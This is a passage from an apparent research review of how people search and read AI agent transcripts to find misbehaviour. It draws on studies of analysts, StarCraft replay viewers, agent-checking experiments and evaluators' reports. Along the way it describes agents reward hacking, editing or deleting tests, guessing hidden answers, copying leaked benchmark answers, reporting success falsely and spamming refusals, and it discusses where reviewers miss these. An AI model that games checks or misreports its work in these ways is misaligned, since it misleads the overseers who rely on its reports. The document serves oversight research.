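Both articles that blamed the software had been on the list of 29 from the start. The analyst could recognise the right answer but stopped before looking for it, and had once missed it while reading for something else.

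### What the queries missed and what the analysts skipped

The table shows each analyst's final list, with the four who relied on no high-value document first.

| Analyst | Minutes | Documents on list | High-value ones on list | Documents opened | High-value ones opened | Errors in spoken briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 194 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
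| 9 | 44 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 73 | 161 | 6 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 68 | 169 | 7 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 419 | 7 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 73 | 66 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 0 |

The figures for participant 5 are uncertain. Patterson and colleagues write in their text that this analyst opened six high-value documents and relied on three documents, all of high value. Their tables list two high-value documents opened and one relied on. The tables are probably right about the documents relied on, because one of the three was an article from two days after the launch, which the researchers elsewhere use as an example of a low-value document.

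Each of the eight analysts had nine high-value documents to find, for a total of 72 chances. By the figures in the table, their queries returned 43 and they opened 14. The queries therefore missed 29, and the analysts did not open another 29 that were on their lists. Participant 8's list contained eight of the nine, but the analyst opened 12 other documents instead. Narrowing too early explains what happened to participants 3 and 9, but participant 8 chose badly from a good list.

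The analysts could choose documents only by title and date, and titles could mislead them. One authoritative-sounding title, "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings", belonged to a one-paragraph abstract. Still, the titles helped somewhat. The analysts found 14 high-value documents, whereas they would have found about 5 by opening the same number at random from their lists.

Participants who missed most of the nine documents could still give an accurate briefing, because the documents largely overlapped. Participant 4 opened only two and made no errors. Similarly, a reviewer who wants a few examples of a common problem can miss many of the transcripts that show it. A reviewer who has to find every serious incident needs a more complete search, because finding one incident does not reveal the others.

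### Why some analysts did better

The four analysts who relied on at least one high-value document spent 78 minutes on average and opened 22 documents. The other four spent 32 minutes and opened 7. The two groups had similar experience, averaging 10.5 and 11 years.

In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, a journal article on the same study, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) argue that persistence is the best explanation. They found little support for the nine other explanations they considered, including search skill and prior knowledge of the launch. In the 1999 report, they warned that the numbers were small, they had run several tests, and the statistics were suggestive at most.

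With four people in each group, a useful skill could easily fail to produce a significant difference. Participant 7 already knew that the failure involved guidance software, searched for "software" and "guidance", and got the list with the highest share of high-value documents. No other analyst used either word. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an analyst who finds a detailed account has more to follow up and so takes longer. The best evidence that persistence helps may be participant 9, who corrected the main error simply by reading more, though this was after the researchers had asked for a demonstration of how to check the answer.

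### Staying with the first list

Several analysts said aloud that they ought to run another search for something specific, but did not run it. Some were also uneasy because they could not tell what else the database contained. By then they knew the titles on their list and had sorted it by date, marked some documents and arranged their windows. They would have lost all of that by running a new query.

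These analysts opened between 4% and 23% of the documents on their lists and then stopped work altogether, well before their time ran out, even though the patch-leaving rule would justify staying longer with a list when a new one takes a lot of work to set up.

Transcript review software can save some of this effort by keeping marks, notes and reading history when the reviewer starts a new query. A second query could find many more bad transcripts. Suppose a reviewer of the 10,000-transcript archive requires three words, and each requirement independently keeps 80% of the 20 bad transcripts. About 10 will remain on the list. A second query in different words that does equally well, and whose misses are independent of the first query's, would raise the total to about 15. Two queries by the same person will probably miss some of the same transcripts, so it may be better for a colleague who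 has not seen the first query to write the second.

### Errors in the briefings

Patterson and colleagues checked each briefing on 20 points. The two groups covered about the same number of points, but the analysts without good documents made six errors in their spoken briefings and the others made none. (Participant 7 made one in a written version.) In one of the six, an analyst misremembered the time of the explosion. The other five came from three sources.

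The first source of error was relying on assumptions that usually hold. Rockets usually fail for mechanical reasons, and participant 9 interpreted the early article as describing a mechanical failure. Participant 3 said that insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it often does, but these satellites were uninsured.

The second source of error was mistakes in the documents. Participant 6 repeated an article's claim that the guidance system had reset itself in flight. The last document the analyst opened gave the correct explanation, but by then the analyst was thinking about why testing had not caught the fault, and showed no sign of noticing the conflict. Participant 7 read both documents and a third, saw that they disagreed, and trusted a later account from a more authoritative publication.

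The third was outdated information. Participant 6 reported that the loss had ended the research programme that owned the satellites. An article from June 1996 said so, and one from July seemed to agree. But in April 1997 the programme announced that it would rebuild all four satellites. Participant 6 also said that the next launch was about six months late, when the delay was more than a year. Checking against a second source would not have prevented these errors, because the sources were equally out of date.

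The choice of search words may have contributed to the errors. Participants 3, 6 and 9 all required "1996" in their searches, and only 14% to 27% of the documents on their lists were from after that year. For four of the other five analysts, the share was 33% to 44%; the researchers did not calculate it for participant 5. The three who used "1996" made all six errors. Requiring the word favoured reports written before the corrections came in, although it looked like a harmless way to specify the event.

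Transcripts can mislead readers in similar ways. An agent may restore a test file at message 40 and delete it at message 90, so a reviewer who stops reading at message 40 will wrongly report that the file was still there at the end. The agent's commentary, code comments and closing message may all agree, but the same model wrote them, so they do not confirm one another.

In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001) turned the findings into nine design ideas, including software that critiques a user's search tactics, helps find high-value documents, or looks for updates to information the user has already accepted.

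### How the analysts decided to stop

Most of the analysts stopped when they could answer each part of the question in enough detail for a minor briefing. Several said they would check more sources for a more important audience. The fastest finished in 24 minutes and the slowest in 96, so the length of the session did not force them to stop.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Participant 6, who made the most errors, was "very confident" because "everybody agrees", and had judged from the remaining titles that nothing new would turn up. Others based their confidence on the quality of their sources or on whether two independent sources agreed, but nobody based it on having looked for later updates.

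This way of stopping works less well for a reviewer looking for misbehavior. The analysts knew that a rocket had failed, so they could at least tell when part of the answer was missing. A reviewer can answer "I found no problems" after reading any number of transcripts, and that answer will always seem complete. Reviewers therefore need a stopping point that does not depend on feeling finished, such as a fixed number of randomly chosen transcripts.

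### Watching a supposed AI play StarCraft

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, studied people who could view the whole record. Ten pairs of students reviewed a 16-minute replay of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and send armies across a map. The researchers could not find an AI that played well enough, so they used a game between two human professionals and told the students that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws.

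The students generally believed the story. One concluded from a player's behaviour that the player "must have been programmed to spam". The study cannot measure whether people would have found real AI faults, because there were none. It does record where people looked, what they asked and which events they overlooked.

All 20 students had played StarCraft for at least 10 hours, and none studied computer science. They could pause, rewind, change the speed, move around the map and inspect individual buildings. Each pair wrote down "key decision points", events critical to the game's outcome. The researchers then played back recordings of the session and asked the students why they had looked where they did.

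The pairs took between 21 and 61 minutes, or 1.3 to 3.8 times the length of the replay. Three pairs never rewound. Pair 3 rewound 12 times, and pair 10 did so too often for the researchers to count. One student in pair 10 complained that too much was happening at once to follow.

### What the students asked and why they moved

The students asked each other 202 questions. Most (148, or 73%) were about what was happening or had happened, such as whether a player was building anything new. Only 21 (10%) asked why a player had or had not done something. Earlier studies of people using AI systems had found much more demand for answers to "why" questions. Penney and colleagues compared the students with professional commentators on two other matches and found that about half of the commentators' explanations answered "what" questions.

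Pairs 3 and 10 asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the percentages depend heavily on a few people. Students may also have kept quiet when they thought their partner would not know the answer. Still, about half of the "why" questions followed a surprise, such as a large army sitting unused in a corner. Two pairs who thought they were seeing standard play asked no "why" questions. If reviewers behave the same way, they will seldom investigate an action that looks routine, and those who do not know what routine work looks like will have trouble spotting exceptions.

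A menu showed everything under construction in two clicks, but some students inspected buildings one at a time instead. Pair 3 made seven moves to answer one question about what was happening.

In the interviews, students explained 141 of their moves around the game. In 46% of cases they were generally keeping an eye on events, in 26% they were following up something new, and in 21% they were checking whether something they had already looked at had changed. In the remaining 8% or so, they looked something up because their knowledge of the game might be out of date.

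Experienced commentators reduced this checking by keeping a display of actions in progress on screen. Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, analysed commentary on ten professional matches and found that this display was almost always visible. A similar display for a transcript could list the files an agent has changed and the sub-agents still running, and update as the reviewer scrolls. Reviewers would then not have to reconstruct the current state from earlier messages.

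### The events that students overlooked

The pairs recorded 228 decision points. Most were about building or fighting, and far fewer were about moving units or scouting (sending a unit to see what the opponent is doing).

Eight pairs treated building a new base as a key decision, and each recorded at least three new bases. The game's log shows that players built eight, which provides a rare check on what people missed. Only pair 3 recorded all eight. By the published counts, the eight pairs together recorded about 51 of a possible 64, or 80%.

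Penney and colleagues could attribute nine of the misses to something else that had drawn the students' attention, and in eight of those it was units that were fighting or might soon fight. The most commonly missed base came late in the game, when the map held hundreds of objects. But some pairs missed a base at 1 minute 30 seconds, when there were only 13 objects, so crowding alone does not explain the misses.

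The students almost stopped mentioning scouting in their notes once fighting began, although the players continued to scout and at least one student had called good scouting critical. Similarly, a reviewer following a long series of crashes and repairs in a transcript might miss the agent reading a file that contains the answers. One remedy is to go through the record again looking for a single kind of event, or to have software list every instance of it, as the game's log did for new bases.

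Pairs that spent longer did not clearly record more bases. Pair 3 took 55 minutes and recorded all eight, but pair 10 took 61 minutes and recorded six. Pairs 1 and 2 recorded seven each in about 21 minutes. The comparison is rough because the pairs were also recording other kinds of event and did not set out to list every base.

### Narrowing too early and having too many paths

The analysts narrowed the database to a short list and then did not look outside it. The students could see everything but had to choose among many paths, most only a few clicks long, while the game kept adding new ones. Students who did not pause or rewind missed their chance to see an event, whereas a document that an analyst skipped was still there, unchanged, to return to later.

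A reviewer choosing among 10,000 transcripts is in much the same position as the analysts. A second query, a random sample or a less restrictive scanner can find transcripts that the first list left out. Long runs with many sub-agents are more like the StarCraft replay, because several things happen at once and any of them could matter. Penney and colleagues suggest letting viewers save a path for later, so that they don't forget it while they finish what they are doing. This would also help a reviewer who notices a suspicious command while checking something else.

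Transcripts are easier to search than the replay in that reviewers can read them at their own pace, and ordinary transcripts from a single agent also have a clear order. Transcript reviewers probably share the students' habit of following conspicuous events more than their feeling of being overwhelmed.

### One session is not a working week

Participants in both studies did an unfamiliar task once. Patterson and colleagues deliberately chose a subject outside the analysts' main expertise. According to the 2001 article, analysts normally follow particular countries or technologies, receive hundreds of messages a day that match their saved keywords, and take about seven years to become expert. Someone who reviews transcripts every day could similarly learn which tasks tend to break, which scanner flags to distrust and which queries work. They could also get used to finding nothing and close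 transcripts sooner. One session cannot show which of these changes would matter more.

The targets were also much more common than serious misbehavior is likely to be. Most of the analysts' documents were relevant, and the students saw a new base every two minutes on average. Neither group had to search for days for something that might not exist.

A review team could collect the missing evidence from its own work. If its software logs each query, the transcripts on each list, and the ones reviewers open, the team can add seeded cases and see at which step any missed case was lost. After a few months, it could also compare new reviewers with experienced ones on the same archive.

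## Experiments with people checking agents' work

In 2026, several research groups ran experiments in which people checked the work of language-model agents. The researchers knew which results were wrong, so they could count the errors people missed. In nearly all of these experiments, participants looked at one run at a time, so the findings don't cover how reviewers choose which transcripts to open.

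### Wrong results that people accepted

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. It displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent three set tasks at once and worked with it until they were satisfied. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Because people could change the plan or try again, these figures measure how well the person and agent worked together,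 not how well people read the record.

The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart, but the browser had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant trusted the result despite noticing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarking that this rather defeated the point.

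Nine of the 12 participants complained that the record of the agent's work was wordy or repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the record only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. People who check this way catch absurd results but can miss an estimated ticket price, because it looks just like a real one.

### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, saw finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. Each display came with three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer.

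| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short written justification with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

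People did best with the specification, but each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Each display had about 23 judgements of wrong answers, and the best and worst displays differed by six. People also spent longest on the specification and went back to the full record more often when using it (eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citation display). Some found the checklist confusing because it was separated from the order of events, though the confusion may have helped if it sent them to the evidence.

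### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When people accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that they believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

An agent can choose the wrong steps or carry out the right steps badly. Reviewers who compare an agent's steps with what they would have done themselves check only the choice of steps. In the aquarium task, the sensible steps are to look up the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the cost of passes. An agent can follow all of these steps and still get the wrong answer because it invented one of the prices. A flowchart shows the steps clearly but leaves out details such as the invented price.

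Looking at the process did help people notice missing steps. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the writers of some reviews had children, as the task required. But the presence of evidence could mislead people, just as a sensible plan could. When a screenshot contained the kind of information they would have used, people took it as confirmation without checking what it showed.

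Reward hacking can be hard to spot for the same reason. In the invented leap-year run, the agent took the same steps it would have taken in an honest repair.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the standard record. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the runs. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per run and could use the web freely.

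The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Standard record | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
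| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

For time, dividing the difference of 41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives an effect size of roughly 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. The interval for time includes zero, so the gain in speed could be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

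Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the standard record to 37 with the other display. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer right answers, two with the standard record and none with the other display.

With the new display, people who missed an error were more confident (4.8) than people who caught one (4.2). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task on the web, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

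A transcript summary that relies on the agent's commentary would have the same weakness. A safer summary would tick a requirement only when a tool output supports it and otherwise show the question mark.

### Criteria that change during checking

In the first study, people often changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the agent's output. Some added menu items to the order or asked for a different format. One noticed that the agent had returned five of six relevant recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". The three people who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day each wanted a different remedy, such as using the average, the highest price or weekends only.

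The researchers also had to adjust their scoring. In the first study, they scored each run against the goal as the participant had revised it. In the second, they had planned to treat every answer as right or wrong, but realised partway through that "insufficient information" was a fair verdict for some tasks. They decided which tasks these were before analysing the results.

Some of this does not carry over to transcript review. A user may decide that five recipes are enough, but a reviewer has to judge the agent against the instructions it received. Instructions leave gaps, and agents fill them without saying so. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington state when pricing a children's museum, and that it did not when pricing the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box. In both cases it took the easiest path. Reviewers may change their minds about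 whether such a choice counts as a shortcut. If they note each borderline choice, they can tell which earlier transcripts to re-sort.

### Code that passes its tests

Correctness is more clearly defined for code than for some other agent work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent on six short tasks for a gym's software. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks missed in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment also pointed to the problem. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it and question the agent.

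Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The success rate varied widely by task, from 1 in 12 for merging overlapping class times to 9 in 12 for a billing program. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

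Few people failed because they did nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects in other ways.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 attempts, people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code without telling it what to look for. The billing program, for instance, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five other attempts, people saw a result that revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant.

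The people who succeeded had usually thought of a specific possible fault and then looked for it. One noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried it, and found the fault. In the leap-year run, a reviewer could expose the fixed answer immediately by trying 1 March 2028, but would learn nothing from rerunning the 42 tests. A reviewer who can only read the transcript can still check which inputs the agent never tried.

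### What confidence is worth

After each task, people rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) that left a silent defect in place. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and it stayed high in the second half of the session, after they had seen which of their first three programs were faulty.

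If reviewers behave like these programmers, a team that gives second readings only to transcripts the first reader felt unsure about would therefore skip most of the transcripts in which that reader missed a problem. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and one said the opposite. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they dealt with and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

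Neither difference shows that slower or more careful work would have caught more. Fixing a defect takes time, and finding one gives people good reason to feel thorough. Time also doesn't explain why some tasks were harder than others, since people spent longer on the class-times task, where almost everyone failed, than on the billing task.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but more of their checks addressed the task's real risks, and they interpreted the results of those checks better. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and some from the results they saw between rounds, which led one participant to suspect "a trap in the questions". Showing reviewers the seeded cases they missed might have a similar benefit, but this experiment cannot separate the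 effect of seeing results from that of practice.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success restored people's trust. If so, one warning at the start of a reviewing session would have very little effect.

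The evidence for this is thin. The second group had only six people, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). People fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the warning had simply worn off, the six people's rate should have fallen to about that level, but it fell to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably accounts for part of the drop. The paper's figures are also off by one, since its overall rate implies 14 fixes after a visible failure but the two groups add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

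### Measured accuracy and reported ease

Other experiments tested tools for reading transcripts. Some measured whether people got the right answer, while others only recorded their impressions of using the tool.

In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave six people a debugger that presents a run as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of each event and a list of the file changes after each tool call. Another six read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. Everyone first answered 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck repeating the same edit. The median scores were 67% with the debugger and 64% with the raw logs.

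The participants then had 12 minutes each to find two bugs in the scaffolds of other agents. People with AgentStepper succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and people with logs in 2 of 12. Hutter and Pradel left out one person who already knew the agents. In one case, a tool returned a success message although it had not changed the code. The log repeated that message, while AgentStepper's list of file changes showed that nothing had changed.

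Hutter and Pradel report the advantage as statistically significant, but on each bug, three of five people succeeded with the tool and one of six without it. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The explanation for the advantage, which is specific and plausible, supports the tool more than the numbers do.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a clearer gain from showing people a diagram instead of logs. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten excerpts from coding runs, half shown as ordinary logs and half as a diagram with failed actions in red. With the diagram, they got 95% of the questions right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs.

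Either of two differences between the studies could explain why these gains seem at odds with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results. First, participants in the diagram study had a specific question to answer about a short excerpt, and the AgentStepper participants knew that each run contained a bug, but Magentic-UI users had to decide whether anything was wrong. Second, a red mark on a failed command or a list of changed files records what happened, while the ticks in Magentic-UI repeated what the agent had reported. No experiment has yet varied these differences separately.

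*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured only what participants reported. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two long runs in which an agent had worked on their own research questions. Each run produced about 170 papers, experiments and other items. The researchers reviewed one run in a chat window with a file viewer and the other in the Atlas interface, which adds a tree of the agent's decisions, including the options it rejected. Both versions contained the full transcript. Participants rated Atlas much higher for showing what the agent had decided and why (a median of 6.0 against 3.8). Their median workload score was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat window, on a scale that runs to 20.

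Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that people verified the work more accurately. Their best evidence of greater accuracy is a single case from a week of free use. One researcher had the impression from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the decision tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

Smaller studies have the same limit. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated a diagram of an agent's work 4.43 for how easy it was to follow, and rated raw logs and code 2.51 for usability. *TraceView* (2026) asked five researchers whether its display was clear and useful. Such ratings matter to a team that will use a tool all day, but they are poor evidence that the tool finds more problems. AgentStepper, for example, cut average frustration from 5.4 to 2.4 out of 7, including on the questions where it raised the median score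 by only three points.

### Searching many runs

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well people search many transcripts for misbehavior, although one may exist outside computer-science preprints, where most of this work appears. The closest is a small trial in *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026). The paper's tool turns each run into a graph of actions, merges repeated actions into one node, and colours the actions by whether the agent was locating a bug, fixing it or testing the fix.

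Five people each had ten minutes to find runs with five particular features in a set of 25 runs. The features included a command repeated at least 20 times and a tool output longer than 20,000 characters. With a plain command-line viewer, the group got 2 of its 25 combined answers right. With graphs, it got 21 right, and three of the five people finished early.

Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they had practised by the time they saw the graphs. Jyu and colleagues also note that the tasks may have favoured visual search. A more important limitation for reviewers is that a short program could have counted all five target features without error. A command repeated 20 times may mean that an agent is stuck or that it is rerunning an unreliable test until it passes, and someone still has to read the run to judge which. The trial shows how badly people do at finding even simple patterns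 in raw logs under time pressure, but it did not test whether they would recognise cheating.

### Expecting to find errors

The participants in these experiments also had good reason to expect errors. Half or more of the answers were wrong in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second and third studies, and four of Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks began with faulty code. In the invented archive, only one transcript in 500 is bad. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer searching that archive could well do worse than these participants.

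A reviewer who recognised between 39% and 54% of problems, as in the experiments, would find about five or six of the 12 bad transcripts in the scanner's top 240 and miss the rest. This is a rough estimate, because the participants were looking for wrong answers and faulty code, and some misbehavior is easier to spot.

People who use agents in their ordinary work appear to check less than people in experiments. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much to read. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents in four ways, by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the finished work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*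 (2026) summarizes the practice described in those interviews as spot-checking and rules of thumb. Paid reviewers have more reason to read closely, and may do better than people in either setting.

An experiment with planted problems could measure how much reviewers miss, if the problems were as hard to find as real ones. For a test of people reviewing an agent-written research paper, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used a language model to plan 25 errors per paper and grade them as easy, medium or hard to find. It then removed any that a reviewer would have almost no chance of finding in the time allowed. Removing these errors is sensible when comparing two ways of reviewing, but it would make any estimate of how much reviewers miss too low.

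## Reports from organisations that review evaluation transcripts

Few experiments have studied searches of large archives, but evaluators do such searches as part of their work. Three groups have described theirs in detail: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI in the US, and the Princeton-led team behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. All three wrote up searches that had found something, so their reports show that a method can find a certain kind of problem but give little evidence of how often it misses one.

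The groups also work together. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI says it contributed its lessons to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, which has authors from all three groups. When these sources recommend the same practice, they are partly repeating one another.

### Reading a sample in full

UK AISI began its study of nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks by reading transcripts of failed attempts at ten of the tasks. Its reviewers looked mainly for bugs and for agents that might have done better with a different set-up, and noted whatever stood out. Besides the model that submitted refusals as answers, they found models that gave up partway. One began its message giving up with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". Another kept repeating the same tool calls, and a third switched back and forth between approaches.

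Reading transcripts can turn up things that nobody thought to look for, and it needs no preparation. But it takes up the reviewer's time, so it suits problems that affect a large share of runs. If a model refuses in 30% of its attempts, ten random transcripts have a 97% chance of including a refusal. Rare cheating takes much more reading to find. On a programming test called SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found seven successful cheats in 2,490 runs. A reviewer would have to read about 870 of those runs, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At ten minutes each, that would take 145 hours.

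UK AISI's reviewers read only transcripts of failed attempts, so they could not have found an agent that passed by cheating. UK AISI later wrote that it needed a stricter procedure, in which reviewers record whether each feature is present or absent and choose transcripts in a way that lets them put bounds on how common each feature is.

### Choosing by length, score or error

Reviewers can sort an archive by length, score or error message at almost no cost. Each points to different problems.

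UK AISI found the worst fault in its results by looking at transcript length. About 30% of the refusing model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of the same refusal, mostly sent through the tool for submitting answers. The model called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The reviewers already knew from reading transcripts that this model refused tasks, but they hadn't known that it refused too often for UK AISI to judge which tasks it could solve.

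Scores can help reviewers find broken tests. Kirgis and colleagues searched for oddly low scores on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles an airline's customers. They used the tasks that stood out to write a question for two language models, which judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The models received each transcript, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the grade. People then checked every task. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

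The test's usual score is the share of tasks that an agent passes every time in repeated attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents had consistently passed fewer than 2% of the removed tasks. But removing hard but sound tasks that no agent passes would also raise the score, so the claim that these tasks were faulty depends on the manual check. Another team had independently reported many of the same faults, which gives the check some support.

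Reviewers who start from tasks with very low scores will miss faults that let agents pass when they should not. To find those faults, they have to read successful runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with successes that took suspiciously few steps, and with agents that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. UK AISI checked for runs with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. A short run deserves attention when other attempts at the same task took far longer, but not just for being short, since most of UK AISI's transcripts under 100 messages were successes. Checking short runs would still miss the agent in the leap-year example, which cheated after about 140 messages of ordinary work.

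Whether to read transcripts of passed or failed tasks depends on what the team wants to know. CAISI found that agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models it ran on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, tried at least once to guess the secret text that counts as a solution, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited the tests, but the grader restored the originals before scoring. Because these attempts did not affect any score, a team checking whether its results are valid can read those transcripts later, but they are among the most useful for a team studying how an agent behaves.

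Error messages quickly reveal missing software and exhausted limits, but they are less useful for finding problems when normal runs also contain many errors. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports at least one failed tool call in 98% of unsuccessful runs and 100% of successful ones. A reviewer who searched those runs for errors would have to read nearly all of them.

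A cue can also seem more useful for identifying failures than it is. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the same team's scanner flagged obstacles such as browser crashes in 56% of failures and only 2% of successes. But its instructions were to flag only runs that ended without a final answer. Few such runs could have succeeded, so much of the difference came from the instructions.

### Reading only part of a transcript

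Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so that reviewers can cover more transcripts. If a reviewer reads only 20 messages of each 400-message transcript and the time falls in proportion, they can cover 20 transcripts in the time it would take to read one in full. The start gives the task and its rules, and the end shows how the run finished.

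This method works well for finding agents that give up. In three of the models UK AISI examined, long messages became more common as a run went on, and stretches of long messages tended to coincide with fewer tool calls. The method is poor at catching an agent that looks up the answer halfway through a run and then presents it as its own work.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This takes a few minutes even in a very long run, but something has to point to the moment first, such as an error or a scanner's citation. Those turns may also leave out the event that shows how to judge the moment. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team found agents that came across the official answer to a question and did not simply copy it. GPT-4.1 saw one in an online summary of a research paper and decided not to use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looking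 for the closest late-night restaurant to a park, found the answer "McDonald's" in a published copy of the test. It then planned a search to check the opening hours and the distance. A reviewer who stopped reading when the agent found the answer could easily have recorded both cases as the same kind of cheating.

The rules can also be missing from the part of a transcript that a reviewer reads. Many actions are acceptable in one task and forbidden in another, so a reviewer who reads only the middle of a run still needs the instructions from the start.

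### Keyword searches

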